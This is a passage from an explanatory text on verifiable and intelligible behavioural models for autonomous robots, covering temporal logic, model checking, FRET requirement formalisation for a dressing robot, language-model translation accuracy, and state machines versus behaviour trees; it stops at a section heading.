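# Verifiable and intelligible behavioural models for autonomous robots

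## What a behavioural model is and what verification can show

A behavioural model is an explicit description of which action a robot takes in which situation. It may be a diagram of states and arrows, a set of decision rules, or a behaviour tree, a tree of conditions and actions that the robot re-evaluates at regular intervals to choose its next action. People can read such a model and debate whether, say, a hospital delivery robot should wait for a patient in the corridor or drive round them. A computer can also check the model through formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to cover every behaviour the model allows, including those nobody thought to test. The results apply to the model, and the proof alone does not establish how far they carry over to the physical robot.

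### Which part of the robot the model describes

Robot software is usually organised in layers. Perception turns camera images, laser scans and other sensor readings into a description of where the robot is, what is nearby and how it moves. Decision-making uses that description to choose the next action. Motion control turns the chosen action into commands for motors, brakes and steering, and keeps correcting them.

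The names and boundaries of the layers vary between designs. *Cross-Layer Formal Verification of Robotic Systems* (Raïs, Brunel and colleagues, 2024) puts an executive layer between decisions and low-level tasks; it gives the decision layer a set of skills to choose from, such as going to a given place. *AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) calls the part that coordinates the skills the "deliberation layer", which is often a behaviour tree. *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics* (Fisher, 2019) compares the division to flying, where an autopilot holds the aircraft level and on its path, while the pilot decides where to go, when to change route and what to do in an emergency. A behavioural model describes the pilot's share of the work. In a self-driving car, the component that does this work decides whether to stay in lane or proceed through an intersection. It is typically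 a finite-state machine (a fixed list of states with rules for moving between them), according to *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023).

A behavioural model represents the other layers only by brief reports, such as "path blocked", "destination reached" or "grasp failed". This keeps the model small enough to read and check, but it also means that a decision rule can be correct even when the camera misses a person in the robot's way.

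Proofs about motion control use different mathematics. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) used differential equations to model the steering and speed controller of Autoware, an open-source driving platform, and proved that the modelled vehicle stays close to its planned trajectory. The proof did not show that Autoware itself behaves like the model, so Ishii also monitored simulated drives for violations of the model's constraints. In those drives, the software came within about 0.2–0.4 metres of its target points.

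### States, transitions and runs

Take a warehouse robot with three states: moving, waiting and stopped. A state is a situation that the model distinguishes from others, and a transition is a permitted step from one state to the next. The robot starts in waiting, and its transitions are these:

- From waiting, it goes to moving when the path is clear, goes to stopped when someone presses the emergency button, and otherwise stays in waiting.
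- From moving, it goes to waiting when a person steps into the path, goes to stopped when someone presses the button, and otherwise stays in moving.
- From stopped, it goes to waiting when an operator resets it, and otherwise stays in stopped.

A run is an endless sequence of states that begins at the starting state and follows a transition at every step, such as waiting, moving, moving, waiting, stopped, and so on. Three states and eight transitions already give infinitely many runs. A real model usually has several such machines side by side, for example one each for the battery, the gripper and the route, and its state is the combination of their states.

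### Properties in words and in temporal logic

A property is a precise statement about behaviour that a model either satisfies or violates. Safety properties require that something bad never happens. For example, a safety property for the warehouse robot could be that it never goes straight from stopped to moving, so that a reset cannot send it off while someone is still leaning over it. Liveness properties require that something good eventually happens, such as the robot moving again whenever it has been waiting. A few steps of a run are enough to show that the safety property has failed, but no finite period of waiting can show that the liveness property has failed, because the robot might still move later.

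Temporal logic is a notation for such statements. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs and has four main operators. G φ means that φ holds at every step from now on, F φ means that φ holds now or at some later step, and X φ means that φ holds at the next step. φ U ψ means that ψ eventually holds and that φ holds until then. With ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", the safety property becomes G(stopped → X ¬moving) and the liveness property becomes G(waiting → F moving). A model satisfies an LTL formula when all of its runs do.

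Computation tree logic (CTL) describes the possible runs that branch from each state. Each of its temporal operators has two forms, one beginning with A, for "on every run from here", and one beginning with E, for "on at least one run from here". AG φ means that φ holds at every state on every run, AF φ means that every run reaches a state where φ holds, and EF φ means that at least one run reaches such a state.

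| Formula | In words | Three-state robot |
|---|---|---|
| G(stopped → X ¬moving) | The robot never goes straight from stopped to moving | Holds |
| G(waiting → F moving) | Every wait ends in movement | Fails |
| G(stopped → (¬moving U waiting)) | After a stop, the robot does not move until it has waited, and the wait does come | Fails if nobody ever resets the robot |
| AG(waiting → AF moving) | The liveness property again, in CTL | Fails |
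| AG EF moving | Wherever the robot has got to, it could still move again | Holds |

The last formula expresses the absence of dead ends and has no equivalent in LTL. CTL, in turn, cannot express F G φ, which means that φ holds permanently from some point on. In practice, a reader may confuse AF with EF and conclude that a robot that can always get moving again will do so, when it may still stand in an aisle all night.

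### How a model checker reaches its answer

A model checker is a program that explores every reachable state of a model to decide whether a property holds. To check the safety property, it starts at waiting, follows each transition and records each new state. It finds that only stopped and waiting can follow stopped, so the property holds. Suppose a programmer then changes the robot so that, after a reset, it resumes whatever it was doing. The model gains a transition from stopped to moving, and the checker returns the run waiting, moving, stopped, moving. This run is a counterexample because it violates the property. Counterexamples are often the most useful result of verification, because an engineer can step through them to see what went wrong.

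Checking the liveness property requires a different method, because a run that violates it never ends. The checker negates the property and searches for a run that reaches waiting and never moves afterwards. It translates the negated property into a small automaton, a machine that accepts exactly the bad runs, and steps the automaton and the model forward together. The combined machine has finitely many states, so if any bad run exists, there is one that enters a loop and repeats it forever. The checker therefore only has to search a finite set of states for such loops. In this example, the loop consists of waiting repeatedly.

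The search is finite, but it can be very large. Each further yes-or-no variable can double the number of states, and twenty of them allow more than a million combinations. Henkel and colleagues consider this growth, called state-space explosion, the reason exhaustive checking cannot handle complete robotic systems. Their tool instead simulates a sample of the model's runs, so it may miss rare cases.

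### Verification, validation and what a proof depends on

The warehouse robot's counterexample describes a person who never leaves the aisle. Is that a fault in the robot? No one would want to repair it by letting the robot drive on. The designer could add a detour to the model, settle for a weaker property, or assume that blockages end. Under the assumptions that after some point the robot is never again stopped, and that it does not wait for ever, the liveness property holds:

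(F G ¬stopped ∧ G F ¬waiting) → G(waiting → F moving)

Model checking cannot determine which of these repairs to make. Fisher distinguishes verification ("are we building the system right?") from validation ("are we building the right system?"). Verification establishes whether a behavioural model satisfies the property, while establishing whether the model and the property are the right ones is a matter of validation and requires knowledge of warehouses.

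Every proof is therefore relative to a model, a property and a set of assumptions about the environment. In an example from Raïs and colleagues, a robot has one skill, driving a given distance, and cannot recharge, so it should eventually stop driving for good (F G ¬running in LTL). This property failed on a coarse model in which the low-level software could report any event at any time, because battery discharge did not limit driving in that model. It held on a finer model where each metre uses two units of charge and the skill fails once the level drops below two. The coarse model did satisfy a weaker property, that *if* the battery eventually stays critical for good, the robot eventually stops driving for good. Both proofs are correct, but the first applies to the real robot only if the finer model's battery figures are accurate, and the second does not guarantee that the robot will stop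 if its battery monitor never reports a critical level.

A controller can satisfy its specification by preventing the environment from meeting the specification's assumptions, because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Software that constructs a controller from a specification may exploit this. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) discuss such controllers in *Realizability Is Not Enough*. In their own experiments, some formally correct controllers entered cycles from which they could not reach the designer's goal. The researchers now check each controller for such cycles before putting it on a robot.

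The model omits some of the robot's behaviour. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a self-driving car with a path planner, a safety system that brakes hard when the car strays from its path near an obstacle, and a steering controller that limits the turning rate at low speed. Each component is sensible alone. But on a sharp turn beside a concrete barrier, the slow car cannot steer fast enough to follow its path and drifts towards the barrier. The safety system then brakes, and the lower speed tightens the steering limit further, so the car can end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. A model of the decision layer that contained only "merge" and "merge complete" would have no run in which this happens. A proof also does not show that the model's symbols match the world. In the model, "person in path" means that the software has reported a person, and Gao, Gautam and colleagues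 (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that verifying a formula exactly does not guarantee that perception applies its terms correctly.

### Why testing alone is weak

Running the robot many times is an alternative to proof, but it takes a large number of runs to show that failures are rare. Suppose that runs are independent and each fails with probability p. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n. Any higher failure rate would produce n clean runs less than 5% of the time, so this value of p is an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence. Gao and colleagues calculate the exact bounds for the small numbers of trials common in robotics, including 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50.

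Three thousand clean runs show only that the robot fails no more than about once in 1,000 runs. At that rate, a fleet that makes 10,000 runs a day could have ten failures daily. The team would need three million clean runs to support a claim of one failure in a million.

Even these numbers overstate the evidence, because they assume that trials are independent. Trials that share a building, an operator or a long continuous run may fail or succeed together. The bound also does not cover conditions that the trials left out. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines the independence assumption with a conservative statistical model, in which doubt about independence eventually undermines the confidence gained from failure-free testing.

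A model checker covers every run of the model, whereas testing covers only some. This is a decisive advantage for finding rare failures in decision logic, and it supports the view in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) that testing and simulation alone are insufficient for autonomous robots. Physical tests are still necessary because they exercise the actual camera, wheels and floor, which the model describes in only a few words.

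### Formal is not the same as intelligible

A model is intelligible when a person can predict from it what the robot will do. It is formal when its notation has an exact meaning that a program can process. A model can have one quality without the other, though people often confuse them, perhaps because small examples have both. A paragraph of plain English may be intelligible but useless to a model checker. Formal models that people struggle to understand are also common. A simple behavioural planner for a car may need fewer than five states, but Wongpiromsarn and colleagues note that corner cases found in testing can turn it into three interacting machines with more than 20 states each, which makes it "almost impossible to analyze or debug". The larger planner is still formally exact, but it has over 8,000 combinations of states.

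Properties can be as hard to read as models. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people understand LTL, found that participants made many errors when translating English sentences into formulas, which anyone who writes a specification must do. Some participants normally used a tool whose checks might have caught some of these mistakes, so the error rate in practice could be lower. People can also write a correct formula while misunderstanding part of it. For example, someone who writes (x U y) ∧ F y may not realise that "until" already requires y to happen. Whether a model is intelligible depends on its readers, so finding out requires experiments with people.

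### What researchers verify in practice

*Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest recent count, narrowing 20,764 search results to 181 papers from 2007 to 2024. All concern robots that can travel through their environment, which excludes fixed factory arms. Model checking appears in 130 of the papers, runtime verification, which checks the robot's behaviour while it operates, in 24, and theorem proving, in which a person guides a program through a proof, in 18. The typical study is much like the warehouse example, since 117 papers describe the robot with states and transitions and 90 state its properties in temporal logic.

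Azaiez and colleagues caution that their search terms included "model checking", "runtime verification" and "theorem proving", which may have inflated the counts for these three methods relative to methods they did not search for by name. The count also covers publications, so it does not show how many robots in service have a verified model.

Only 31 of the 181 papers apply formal methods to a learned component such as a neural network. The yearly number has risen since 2018, but was still no more than six in 2024.

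## Turning hazards into precise requirements

A model checker needs a property to check, and for a robot that works close to people the properties that matter most come from the ways it could hurt someone. Getting from those dangers to temporal logic takes five steps:

1. **Hazard analysis.** Engineers go through the task and record what could go wrong and when.
2. **Requirement in English.** They write down what the robot must do about each hazard.
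3. **Structured requirement.** They rewrite the sentence in a restricted English in which every phrase has one fixed meaning.
4. **Temporal-logic formula.** A tool generates the formula from the structured sentence.
5. **Consistency check.** A solver looks for requirements that no robot could satisfy together.

People do the first three steps, which require most of the judgement. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) applied this process to a robot that helps a person to dress, and recorded what went wrong as well as what worked.

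### From a hazard to a sentence

The dressing robot identifies a garment, prepares it, approaches the user and helps them get their arms into it. Earlier researchers had analysed its hazards in three ways. They looked for mistakes that the person could make at a particular stage, such as moving into the robot's path, and for mistakes that could happen at any stage. For each part of the robot's design, they also considered what would happen if its behaviour were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. These analyses produced 146 requirements in English. Each has an identifier that links it to its hazard and starts with S, C or R, depending on which analysis it came from.

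Advice written for human readers often combines several requirements. Requirement S17, which addresses the hazard of a user obstructing the robot's path, recommended tracking the user, alerting them at a defined boundary "and/or" providing an emergency stop. Nobody can check whether a robot satisfies S17 until someone decides what "and/or" means. Chakraborty and colleagues split it into three requirements: pause and remind the user to keep still when a collision threatens, alert a user who leaves the robot's operating range, and make an emergency stop when there is a risk of collision.

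### FRET's sentence pattern

For the third and fourth steps, they used the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), open-source software from NASA's Ames Research Center. Its restricted English, FRETISH, has seven fields in a fixed order.

| Field | What it settles | Example from the dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The modes of operation in which the requirement applies | in detectionMode |
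| Condition | What triggers the response | upon loss_of_user_tracking |
| Component (compulsory) | Which part of the system must comply | Robot |
| Shall (compulsory) | That the sentence is a requirement | shall |
| Probability | How likely the response must be | with probability ≥ 0.9 |
| Timing | When the response must hold | immediately |
| Response (compulsory) | What must then be true | satisfy motion_stopped |

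*Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact meanings. "Upon" triggers the response when a condition becomes true, whereas "whenever" requires the response at every step at which the condition is true. If a requirement has no scope, it applies to the whole run. If it has no timing, FRET uses "eventually". Four of the dressing robot's requirements, all about communication with the user, have no timing, so no delay, however long, violates them.

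FRET builds each temporal logic formula from the values of the fields, so users don't have to write it by hand. Even specialists get such formulas wrong. When Mavridou and colleagues extended FRET to probabilities, they tested its formulas on more than 7,000 randomly generated models and found an error in one of their own building blocks. The block enforced a requirement during a mode of operation only if that mode later ended, so a robot that never left the mode could violate the requirement and still satisfy the formula.

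### One requirement, from English to logic

Requirement S04_a reads in English: "The robot shall detect loss of user tracking and immediately stop robot motion." In FRETISH it becomes:

Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped

With the two names shortened to *lost* and *stopped*, FRET generates this LTL formula:

G((¬lost ∧ X lost) → X stopped) ∧ (lost → stopped)

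- ¬lost ∧ X lost picks out the last step before tracking fails: the robot still has the user now and will have lost them at the next step.
- → X stopped requires the robot to be stationary at that next step, which is the same step at which tracking fails.
- G applies the rule throughout the run, so it covers every new loss of tracking.
- lost → stopped deals with the start. If the robot has no track of the user at the first step, there is no earlier step from which the first half of the formula could catch the change.

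The formula allows the robot to halt for one step when tracking fails and then move on while it still cannot find the user, because "upon" applies only to the moment of loss. Replacing "upon" with "whenever" would give G(lost → stopped), which keeps the robot still until tracking returns. An engineer reading the original English sentence would probably assume this stronger version. The industrial partner in Mavridou and colleagues' work, an aerospace research centre, gave a related warning that FRET's conditions and modes require a deeper understanding of the semantics than a novice's intuition provides.

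"Immediately" also needs care. In FRET it means within the same logical time step, and Chakraborty and colleagues point out that this does not establish zero delay in the physical robot. If a step lasts a tenth of a second and the arm moves at a quarter of a metre per second, the arm can travel 2.5 centimetres within one step. The real delay also includes the time the software takes to detect that it has lost the user. The English requirement included *detecting* the loss, but the formula has no separate symbol for detection. If *lost* stands for a report from the tracking software, a tracker that never reports a loss still satisfies the formula.

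### How 146 requirements became 117

Two researchers formalised all 146 requirements over ten weeks. An expert on robot-assisted dressing and an expert on FRET then checked every result. The team spent about ten hours discussing ambiguous or incomplete requirements with the dressing expert, which averages about four minutes for each of the 146. In an aviation project, Mavridou and colleagues needed about 30 hours of discussion to confirm the meaning of 21 requirements, most of them probabilistic, or about an hour and a half each. Chakraborty and colleagues did not count how many of their first attempts they changed because of the dressing expert's answers, so their study cannot show how often a formalisation made without such an expert would be wrong.

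After splitting and merging, the 146 original requirements became 117 different FRETISH requirements, because several hazards called for the same behaviour. All 146 are still represented in the final set. The largest reduction, from 34 to 20, was among requirements about what the robot can do and what authority the person keeps. The team kept the links from each merged requirement to all its hazards, so an engineer who later wants to relax a requirement can see every danger it addresses.

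Of the 117 requirements, 44 use "immediately" and 38 use "before", which together make up 70.1%. "Immediately" covers reactions, such as stopping when tracking fails, and "before" covers order, such as validating a garment before confirming that it is the right one. Another 15 use "always", and only ten set an explicit time limit with "within". The four earlier case studies in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) relied mostly on "eventually", "always" and "at the next timepoint". Close contact with a person may explain the difference, but Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that one dressing robot is too little evidence for a rule about human–robot teams.

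### Invented numbers and lost distinctions

Formal requirements need numbers in place of adjectives. "Timely" corrective action became action within 30 seconds in one requirement and within five ticks of the model's clock in another. A "high level of accuracy" in detecting collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. These figures are based on the dressing expert's experience of laboratory experiments. FRET can force a team to choose a number but cannot check whether it is the right one, and every later proof will use that number without testing it.

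With the value 0.9, a robot can miss one in ten potential collisions with the user and still satisfy the formula. The formula also places no limit on false alarms, although most people would call a detector with frequent false alarms inaccurate. The 30-second limit appears in the generated formula as a bound of 30 on the operator F, so it means 30 seconds only if a step of the model lasts one second.

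Merging can also remove an intended distinction. Under requirement C05_a, the robot must listen for the user's speech while it is talking, and under C05_b it must stop talking when the user speaks. Both became the same FRETISH sentence, which requires the robot to stop its audio when it detects speech. A robot that switched off its microphone whenever it talked would comply with that sentence because it would never detect speech while talking. Chakraborty and colleagues noticed this loss, and they advise against treating requirements as equivalent without going back to the original English wording and the hazard.

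They present a less obvious case as a successful merger. Requirement S11 came from the recommendation that the robot pause if the user moves while close to it. It is now in the same sentence as the first part of S17, where the trigger is a detected potential collision. The two triggers agree only if the software reports a potential collision every time a nearby user moves.

### Whether any robot could satisfy them all

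Each requirement may be sensible alone while the set is impossible. A set of requirements is realisable if some implementation can satisfy all of them whatever its surroundings do. This is more demanding than satisfiability, which needs only one run on which every requirement holds. The dressing study contains a good example of the difference, in three requirements about confirming a spoken command:

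- C02_a: whenever a command is ambiguous or risky, the robot confirms it immediately.
- S02: whenever a spoken command is incomplete, the robot uses more than one kind of input before confirming it.
- S03_b: the same as S02, but for overpowering background noise.

In FRET, "before" forbids confirmation up to and including the step where the robot first uses the additional input. If a command is both risky and incomplete, C02_a therefore requires confirmation at a step where S02 forbids it. The requirements are satisfiable, since both hold on a run where every command is complete and the room is quiet, but they are not realisable, because the robot does not control how people speak or how noisy the room is.

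Chakraborty and colleagues propose changing C02_a so that an ambiguous or risky command also requires more than one kind of input before confirmation. They reran the check but do not report the result, so it is unclear whether the change removed every conflict. The original C02_a required the robot to confirm a risky command, but the new version only restricts when it may do so, which means that a robot that never confirms anything satisfies all three requirements.

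The solver also found violations at the first time step in four of the six categories of requirements. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute these to missing assumptions about how the robot starts. Under requirement R77, for example, dressing must be correct before the task counts as complete. If the specification allows the robot to start with the task already marked complete, R77 can fail before the robot has done anything. An assumption that dressing begins unfinished would exclude that case, but someone has to write it down and make sure that the real software starts that way.

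The rest of the results are incomplete. FRET divides the requirements into groups that share variables and passes each group to a solver called Kind 2. Among the safety requirements, the solver crashed on one group and timed out on two. It also timed out on several groups of capability and authority requirements. A timeout leaves open whether the requirements conflict. The check also ignores probabilities, treating "with probability above 0.9" as certain. The team ran it on one category at a time, so it could not find conflicts between categories. For example, it could not compare C02_a with two requirements from the same hazard, on validating commands and on preventing unsafe ones, because they are in two other categories.

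Passing the check would not guarantee that the requirements are good, because a controller can meet a realisable specification and still get stuck before reaching its designer's goal, as the previous section described.

### Language models as translators

FRET requires a person to rewrite English requirements in FRETISH. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) examined NASA's workflow from requirements to verification and found manual work at every major stage, including this rewriting, matching the requirement's words to the model's variables, and working around what FRETISH cannot express. Large language models are an obvious candidate for the rewriting, and several recent studies have measured how often they make mistakes.

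In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) report the newest figures for robot instructions. They used two leading models and their own much smaller translator, which can run on board a robot, to translate three sets of English sentences into temporal logic. A program then tested whether each formula was logically equivalent to a reference formula.

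| Test set | Claude Opus 5.5, wrong | GPT-6 Astra, wrong | Small onboard translator, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errands: visit places, move objects, take photos | 9.0% | 11.5% | 20.0% |
| Nested formulas about five colours | 26.0% | 26.7% | 33.7% |
| Commands for a mine rover | 2.8% | 3.8% | 4.6% |

Translators correctly translate nearly all commands that combine a few familiar patterns, but they still fail about a quarter of the time on formulas with one temporal operator inside another. In an example from Schön and colleagues, whenever the robot is at a certain street, it must avoid a car park until it has been to a particular house. This rule puts an "until" inside an "always". The rover figures may overstate the translators' accuracy, because a language model had paraphrased the commands. Schön and colleagues note that instructions written by people are scarce.

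Requirements documents are closer to what the dressing team had to translate. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six models on 15 requirements from real software specifications. Each model translated each requirement five times, and Newcomb and Ochoa judged all 450 formulas by hand. First-attempt success rates ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2, though these models are older than those in the table. Only two formulas had faulty syntax. The common faults were omitted parts of the requirement (32 cases), badly formed propositions (29), and formulas that could be true even when the system broke the requirement (23).

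One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions, *e* and *h*. GPT-5 mini produced G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p), where *a* means that automatic control is active and *p* that the override is permitted. This formula permits the override in ordinary circumstances but does not forbid it under *e* or *h*, which the requirement was meant to do. Only 17% of first attempts at translating this requirement succeeded, and four of the six models failed all five times. Many safety requirements likewise allow an action except when someone is in danger.

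### How to check a translation

The robot planner in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) constructs behaviour from translated instructions, so its correctness claim depends on the accuracy of the translation. Outside a benchmark, there is no reference formula to compare the translation with, so researchers have tried other checks.

A grammar can prevent malformed output, and Schön and colleagues' translator can produce only valid formulas. But Newcomb and Ochoa rarely found faulty syntax, so this removes few of the errors that strong models make. Asking a model several times and checking whether its answers agree is more useful, but it misses mistakes that the model repeats. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SCP-NL2TL* with GPT-5.2 on signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for measured quantities and time intervals. Where repeated translations agreed, 37.5% were still wrong.

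Wang and colleagues therefore added back-translation, in which one model turns the formula back into English and another compares the result with the original instruction. Their system combines both signals and withholds doubtful formulas, using a threshold set on examples with known answers. If new instructions resemble those examples, the system can keep the expected share of all inputs that lead to an accepted but wrong formula below a chosen limit. With a limit of 10%, it accepted formulas for 34.7% of the inputs. Because the limit is a share of all inputs, including those withheld, up to 29% of the accepted formulas could still be wrong. On LTL, where the translator made more errors, the system accepted no formulas at that limit.

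Consistency checks can expose mistranslations as well as conflicting requirements. In *LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026), a small model translated "no request shall be granted" as "there are never any requests". The solver detected that this contradicted another requirement, that some request will be made. It would miss a mistranslation that contradicts no other requirement. Some requirements also have no single correct translation. Andresel and colleagues give three readings of "every request is followed by a grant", with the grant in the same step, in the next step or at some later step. Wang and colleagues found 114 instructions in their benchmark that had conflicting reference formulas.

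Rewriting an English requirement as a structured sentence before translating it into logic gives people something they can inspect. Mavridou and colleagues observed in one of their projects that translating requirements through FRETISH was significantly more accurate than translating them straight into temporal logic. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) takes a similar approach, using a language model to break the requirement into a tree of simpler parts and fixed rules to turn the tree into LTL. The resulting formulas had the right meaning for 88.4% of a set of aerospace requirements.

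When two readings remain plausible, the engineer can choose between them by looking at an example. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, built a tool that finds a case where two candidate translations disagree and asks the user which outcome they intended. Together with back-translation and automated tests, this raised the share of the tool's returned answers that were correct from 75% to 91.6% on one dataset. The result may not carry over to engineers and robots, because the tool handles statements about Java programs and, in the evaluation, a program with access to the correct answers stood in for the user. Still, the same kind of question would suit the tracking requirement, such as whether it is acceptable for the robot to stop for one step and then move on while it still cannot find the user.

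## Choosing between state machines, behaviour trees and RoboChart

Once the requirements are settled, the first decision in writing a model to satisfy them is which notation to use. State machines are the traditional choice in robotics. Behaviour trees came from computer games and have spread quickly among roboticists since about 2018. RoboChart is a stricter kind of state machine, designed for verification. This section compares them using the example of a robot that collects parcels from a shelf and carries them to people's offices, stands still when someone is in its way, and recharges when its battery is low.

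### The delivery robot as a state machine

The robot has four states: collecting, delivering, recharging and paused. Its transitions are these:

- From collecting, it goes to delivering once a parcel is on board.
- From delivering, it goes to collecting once it has handed the parcel over.
- From collecting or delivering, it goes to recharging when the battery is low.
- From recharging, once the battery is full, it goes to delivering if it has a parcel and to collecting if it does not.
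- From collecting, delivering or recharging (which includes the drive to the charger), it goes to paused when a person is in the path.
- From paused, once the path is clear, it goes to recharging if the battery is low, and otherwise to delivering or collecting, depending on whether it has a parcel.

In a state machine, the robot is always in exactly one state, so anyone who knows that state can see from its transitions what may happen next. Suppose, though, that the robot is in its delivering state and the battery runs low just as someone steps in front of it. Two transitions apply, and the model doesn't specify which one the robot takes. Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione (2026), in *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution*, note that the designer of a state machine is responsible for making such conditions mutually exclusive. Here, the designer could add "and nobody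 is in the path" to the battery condition.

The transitions also depend on the code inside the states. *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications* (Ghzouli, Berger and colleagues, 2022) found that in SMACH, a popular Python library for state machines, an active state blocks everything else until it returns an outcome. The code in the delivering state must therefore keep checking for people itself, or the robot will never take the transition to the paused state.

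### The same robot as a behaviour tree

A behaviour tree for the robot has a sequence at its root, with four branches:

```
Sequence
  1. Selector:  path clear?       else  stand still
  2. Selector:  battery charged?  else  recharge
  3. Selector:  parcel on board?  else  collect parcel
  4. deliver parcel
```

The root sends out a signal called a tick at a fixed frequency, perhaps ten times a second, and the nodes below pass it on. A node runs only when a tick reaches it, and it immediately returns success, failure or running to its parent. Colledanchise and Ögren (2017), in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, give these rules for each type of node:

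| Node | When ticked | Success | Failure | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Checks a fact | The fact is true | The fact is false | Never |
| Action | Starts or continues an action | The action is complete | The action cannot be completed | The action is under way |
| Sequence | Ticks its children in order until one returns failure or running | All children succeed | A child fails | A child is running |
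| Selector (or fallback) | Ticks its children in order until one returns success or running | A child succeeds | All children fail | A child is running |
| Parallel | Ticks all N children | At least M succeed | More than N − M fail | Otherwise |
| Decorator | Changes the result of its only child, or limits when to tick it | Depends on its rule | Depends on its rule | Depends on its rule |

Suppose the robot is carrying a parcel down an empty corridor. A tick reaches "path clear?", which returns success, so the first selector succeeds and the sequence moves on. The battery and parcel conditions also succeed. The tick then reaches "deliver parcel", which returns running, and so does the root. Someone comes out of an office. On the next tick, "path clear?" fails, so the selector tries "stand still", which returns running for as long as the person is there. The sequence stops at that branch,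 so no tick reaches "deliver parcel" and the robot interrupts its delivery. When the person has gone, the ticks reach "deliver parcel" again. The designer did not have to write a transition back to delivery or record what the robot had been doing.

The order of the branches also makes the robot stand still if its battery runs low as someone steps out. Swapping two branches changes their priority. If somebody takes the parcel off the robot halfway, "parcel on board?" fails and the robot goes back for another. A state machine can do this too, but only if the designer anticipates the event and adds a transition for it.

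Colledanchise and Ögren compare a state machine's transition to a "goto" statement, which jumps to another part of the program and continues from there. A behaviour tree's tick is more like a function call because control always returns to the parent, so a designer can write a branch without knowing what comes after it.

Decorators and parallel nodes cover less common needs. A decorator can swap success and failure, stop an action after a set number of failed attempts, or make it fail if it is still running after a set time. A parallel node with N children succeeds when M of them succeed and fails once more than N − M have failed, because M successes are then impossible. Ghzouli and colleagues examined the two main libraries, BehaviorTree.CPP and PyTrees, and found that a parallel node does not run its children simultaneously, despite its name. It only combines their results differently.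 Actions such as driving and playing a warning sound overlap in time only if the programmer makes them run in the background.

### Two meanings of failure

A designer might prefer to write the tree as a list of emergencies, with normal work at the end:

```
Selector
  1. Sequence:  person in path?  then  stand still
  2. Sequence:  battery low?     then  recharge
  3. Sequence:  (collect a parcel if there is none)  then  deliver parcel
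```

As long as every action works, the robot behaves as before. But if the charger is broken, "recharge" returns failure, and so does its sequence. The selector then moves on to the delivery, just as it would if the battery were full, and the robot sets off with an almost empty battery. Filippone and colleagues found the same weakness in a mission where the robot should enter a recovery mode after losing thrust. If the recovery action fails, the mission continues as normal.

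This happens because a condition returns failure when a fact is false, an action returns failure when something has gone wrong, and the parent node receives the same result in both cases. In the original tree, a failed recharge makes the whole sequence fail, so the robot does not start a delivery. In a state machine, "battery low" and "charging failed" can be separate events with separate transitions.

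### Nodes that restart and nodes that remember

The sequences and selectors described so far start again from their first child at every tick. This keeps the robot responsive, but it does not suit every task. Suppose "deliver parcel" is itself a sequence: drive to the office, announce the delivery, wait for someone to take the parcel. While waiting, the robot would repeat the announcement at every tick, ten times a second.

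A sequence with memory solves this. It skips the children that have already succeeded and returns to the one that is running until the whole sequence succeeds or fails, so the robot announces the delivery only once. Memory at the root of the tree would be dangerous, however, because after one successful check the robot would not tick "path clear?" again until it had finished the delivery. In *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024) describe a tree with such a root as open-loop control and see no benefit in using a tree for it.

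A sequence node with memory can look the same in a diagram as one that restarts. According to Filippone and colleagues, BehaviorTree.CPP uses nodes with memory by default, while PyTrees uses nodes that restart. Anyone who reads or verifies a tree therefore needs to know which library will run it, because a proof that assumes restarting nodes does not apply to a robot that uses nodes with memory.

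Restarting can also make a robot alternate endlessly between two actions. In an example from Iovino and colleagues, a robot must be at the delivery point and holding a cube before it can put the cube down. If the tree checks the location first, the robot drives to the delivery point without the cube, then sets off to fetch it. As soon as it moves, it is no longer at the delivery point, so it turns back. Checking for the cube first prevents this.

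The delivery robot has a similar problem with its battery. If "battery charged?" means "above 20%", the robot leaves the charger at 21% and soon has to return. Iovino and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by assuming that recharging was instantaneous. A real robot needs to record that it is charging, for example with a flag that the software sets at 20% and clears at 90%.

### Shared memory

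Tree libraries usually keep such markers on a blackboard, a shared store of named values that any node and the rest of the robot's software can read and change. Ghzouli and colleagues report that the blackboards they studied originally had no separate areas for different parts of the tree, so names clashed and nodes overwrote each other's data as trees grew. The developers have since added ways to limit access.

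For example, suppose that "deliver parcel" and "recharge" both store their destination in a blackboard variable named *target*. If the robot interrupts a delivery to recharge, it overwrites the recipient's office with the charging station, and when it resumes the delivery it goes to the wrong place. Each branch is correct on its own, and the diagram does not show that they share a variable. Iovino and colleagues discourage using blackboard variables because they make branches less independent, and so make trees harder to change.

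### The cost of adding a behaviour

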